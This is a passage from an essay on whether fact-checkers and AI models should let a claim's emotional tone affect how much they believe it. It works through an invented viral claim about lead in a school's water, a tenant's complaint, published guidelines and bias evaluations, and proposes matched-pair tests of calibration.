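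People who spread falsehoods can exploit this policy by leaving out names, dates and places, so that no checker calls their claims false. Checkers can make this tactic less effective by saying what is missing, because readers can then see that the claim contains nothing to check.

### A viral claim from start to finish

Everything in this example is invented. In July, an anonymous local account posts: "Northvale Water KNEW there was lead in the taps at Hill Street School and let our BABIES drink it for two years. Share before they bury this!!" Two million people see it. A fact-checker checks it first, because lead may have harmed children if the post is true, and many parents will be needlessly frightened if it isn't.

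A fact-checker can set aside the capital letters, the word "babies" and the plea to share, which are only wording. That leaves three assertions: that the school's water contained too much lead, that the company knew and didn't warn the school, and that this lasted two years. The word "KNEW" stays because it is part of the accusation against the company.

Next the checker needs a base rate. The checker has investigated other accusations about contaminated water from anonymous local accounts, and half were about real contamination. Those posts were also furious and viral, so the 50% already reflects both features, and the checker does not lower it further for either.

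If the post is true, there should be water tests, laboratory reports and letters to the school. The regulator's database shows a test above the legal limit in March. The checker estimates that such a record would exist in 80% of cases of real contamination and in 2% of other cases, where it would be due to clerical errors. The record is therefore 40 times as likely if the post is true, which raises the checker's confidence in the post from 50% to 98%.

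Finding no record in the database would have lowered the credence to 17%. But if the regulator tested so rarely that its records included only 10% of real contamination, finding nothing would have lowered it only to 48%. The absence of a record is strong evidence against a claim only if a record would probably exist were the claim true.

The checker then looks at the other two assertions, assuming that the contamination was real:

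| Assertion | Credence before | What the checker finds | How likely the finding is if the assertion is true, compared with if it is false | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company knew and didn't warn the school | 60% | The laboratory sent the company the result in March. The school says it heard only in June, when it shut off the taps. | 3 times as likely | 82% |
| The contamination lasted two years | 30% | A test in March of the previous year was normal. | About a tenth as likely | 4% |

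The school's statement makes only a threefold difference because a school that had ignored a warning might also deny receiving one. The checker asks the company for its side and the anonymous account for its evidence, but neither replies. Under the IFCN code, members should contact the person who made a claim where possible, but a lack of reply should not delay the check.

The answer could read: "A test in March found lead above the legal limit at Hill Street School, and the taps stayed on until June. The company received the result in March. The school says the company didn't warn it until June, which is probably right, but we haven't seen their letters. We found no evidence that the lead problem lasted two years, and a test the year before was normal."

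A one-word verdict would be much worse. "False" would leave parents with a poorer understanding than the post does, even though it would be defensible, since the post as a whole has at most a 4% chance of being exactly true. Cunliffe-Jones separates errors that change the reader's understanding from those that don't, such as naming the wrong type of plane in a report of a crash. The length of the exposure matters to the children's health, so the checker should correct it prominently without implying that the water was safe.

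### When a user describes their own mistreatment

The tenant whose landlord cut off the heating needs a different response, because her story didn't come to attention through wide sharing. The 50% base rate for viral accusations about water therefore doesn't apply to her claim. There may also be no public record to look up, and few fact-checkers would take on a claim that hasn't spread.

An assistant seldom needs to judge whether her story is true, since she is probably asking what to do. It can explain the law on landlords who cut off heating, and suggest that she keep dated photographs of the thermostat, her messages to the landlord and any record of taking the baby to a doctor. This advice is useful if she is telling the truth and gives little help to someone who isn't.

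If an upset tenant says her landlord turned off the heat on purpose, "I can't verify this" would be an accurate reply, but it would sound as if the assistant doubted her, because assistants don't usually say it to people who mention that their train was late. Questions about evidence are fairer if the assistant would also ask them of a calm user. It might ask the tenant how she knows that the landlord acted on purpose. She can feel that the radiators are cold, but she is inferring his motive unless, for example, he sent her a threatening message.

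The assistant should be more careful if the user asks for a public post that names the landlord, since a false accusation could seriously harm him. It could help her describe what she saw and keep her suspicions separate. It should be just as careful when the user is calm, because the possible harm is the same.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 update with examples of how the model should respond to users who express distress or "ungrounded beliefs", including signs of delusions or mania. It should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. This is sensible when someone believes their landlord is controlling their mind through the radiators. It would be a mistake to treat every distressed person with an unverified story this way, because the story may be true. Some landlords do leave tenants without heating, for example.

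### What the published rules require

None of the rules described so far specifies how much weight a checker should give to emotion. The general rules on calibration and even-handedness mostly favour ignoring tone. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude's uncertainty to match the evidence, even when that conflicts with an official body's position. This matters when the accused is an institution, because institutions often deny accusations. They also let Claude appeal to people's emotions when the appeal is accurate and relevant, so they don't treat emotion in itself as a sign of manipulation.

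OpenAI asks its models to apply the same reasoning and standards across similar situations. In its example, a model grading identical proofs of Pythagoras' theorem by Mike and Maria must give both the same score. According to OpenAI's release notes, an August 2026 update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant when a user's question assumes a viral claim is true.

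Under the IFCN code, members must apply the same standard of evidence to equivalent claims, whoever makes them, and should publish relevant evidence on both sides. The code had 163 verified active signatories in March 2026, according to the Polish fact-checker Demagog Association (2026). It doesn't mention tone, but a furious accusation and a calm one with the same content are surely equivalent, so treating the furious one as less credible because of its emotion is hard to reconcile with the code.

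These documents describe intentions, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always meet theirs. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports how the company's own models responded to neutral, slightly slanted and emotionally charged political prompts. The test's principle was that a model may mirror a user's tone, but the tone should not affect its "reasoning, coverage, and factual grounding" (quoted in MediaPost). GPT-5 stayed close to objective on neutral and slightly slanted prompts but showed "moderate bias" on charged ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

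This is a reason to suspect that emotional wording can affect a large assistant. But the charged prompts were also more politically slanted than the others, so either feature could be responsible. The test checked the answers for personal opinions, one-sided coverage and inflammatory language. A model could avoid all three and still give angry claims too little credence.

### How to test a system

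A direct test of whether emotional wording changes a system's credence would compare a charged and a flat version of each claim, using both true and false claims. The two versions should make the same assertions, including any about intention, and people who don't know which claims are true should check that only the emotional tone differs. A second flat version of each claim would show how much the system's credence changes after rewording without added emotion. The system should state probabilities as well as verdicts.

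Within these pairs, wording is no evidence of truth. A system designed to ignore tone should give both versions the same credence on average. One designed to apply a discount of two percentage points should show a gap of about two points, and a gap of 20 would mean the discount was too large. If the gap varies between claims with a standard deviation of ten points, about 200 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of two. The researchers should repeat the test with the source named and with search switched on. Any discount should then shrink or disappear.

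The same method can test for unfairness between speakers. Researchers could change only the name attached to a claim, as in the example of Mike and Maria, or ask speakers of a dialect to rewrite the claim in their own words.

Matched pairs can't show whether a system is calibrated in use, because the researchers choose how many of the claims are true. Testing calibration requires claims sampled from real conversations or feeds, with results reported separately for calm and intense claims and for each group of speakers, so that opposite errors don't cancel out. The samples have to be fairly large. If 80% of 100 intense claims from one group are true, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is more than the discount a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would justify. With 400 claims, the margin is about four points.

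For personal claims, the difficulty is finding out what happened. Developers could use cases that courts or documents later settled, but those cases are probably more serious and better documented than most that users describe.

A developer should let a system use tone only if tone improves its Brier score beyond what the source, the topic and the retrieved evidence already achieve. The test should use claims made after the system's training data ends and from outlets it hasn't seen. In the invented stream, perfect use of emotion improved the score by only 0.0015, and detecting a gain that small with 80% probability would take about 4,000 such claims. A developer who can't collect that many can't reliably tell whether tone is helping, and should leave it out.
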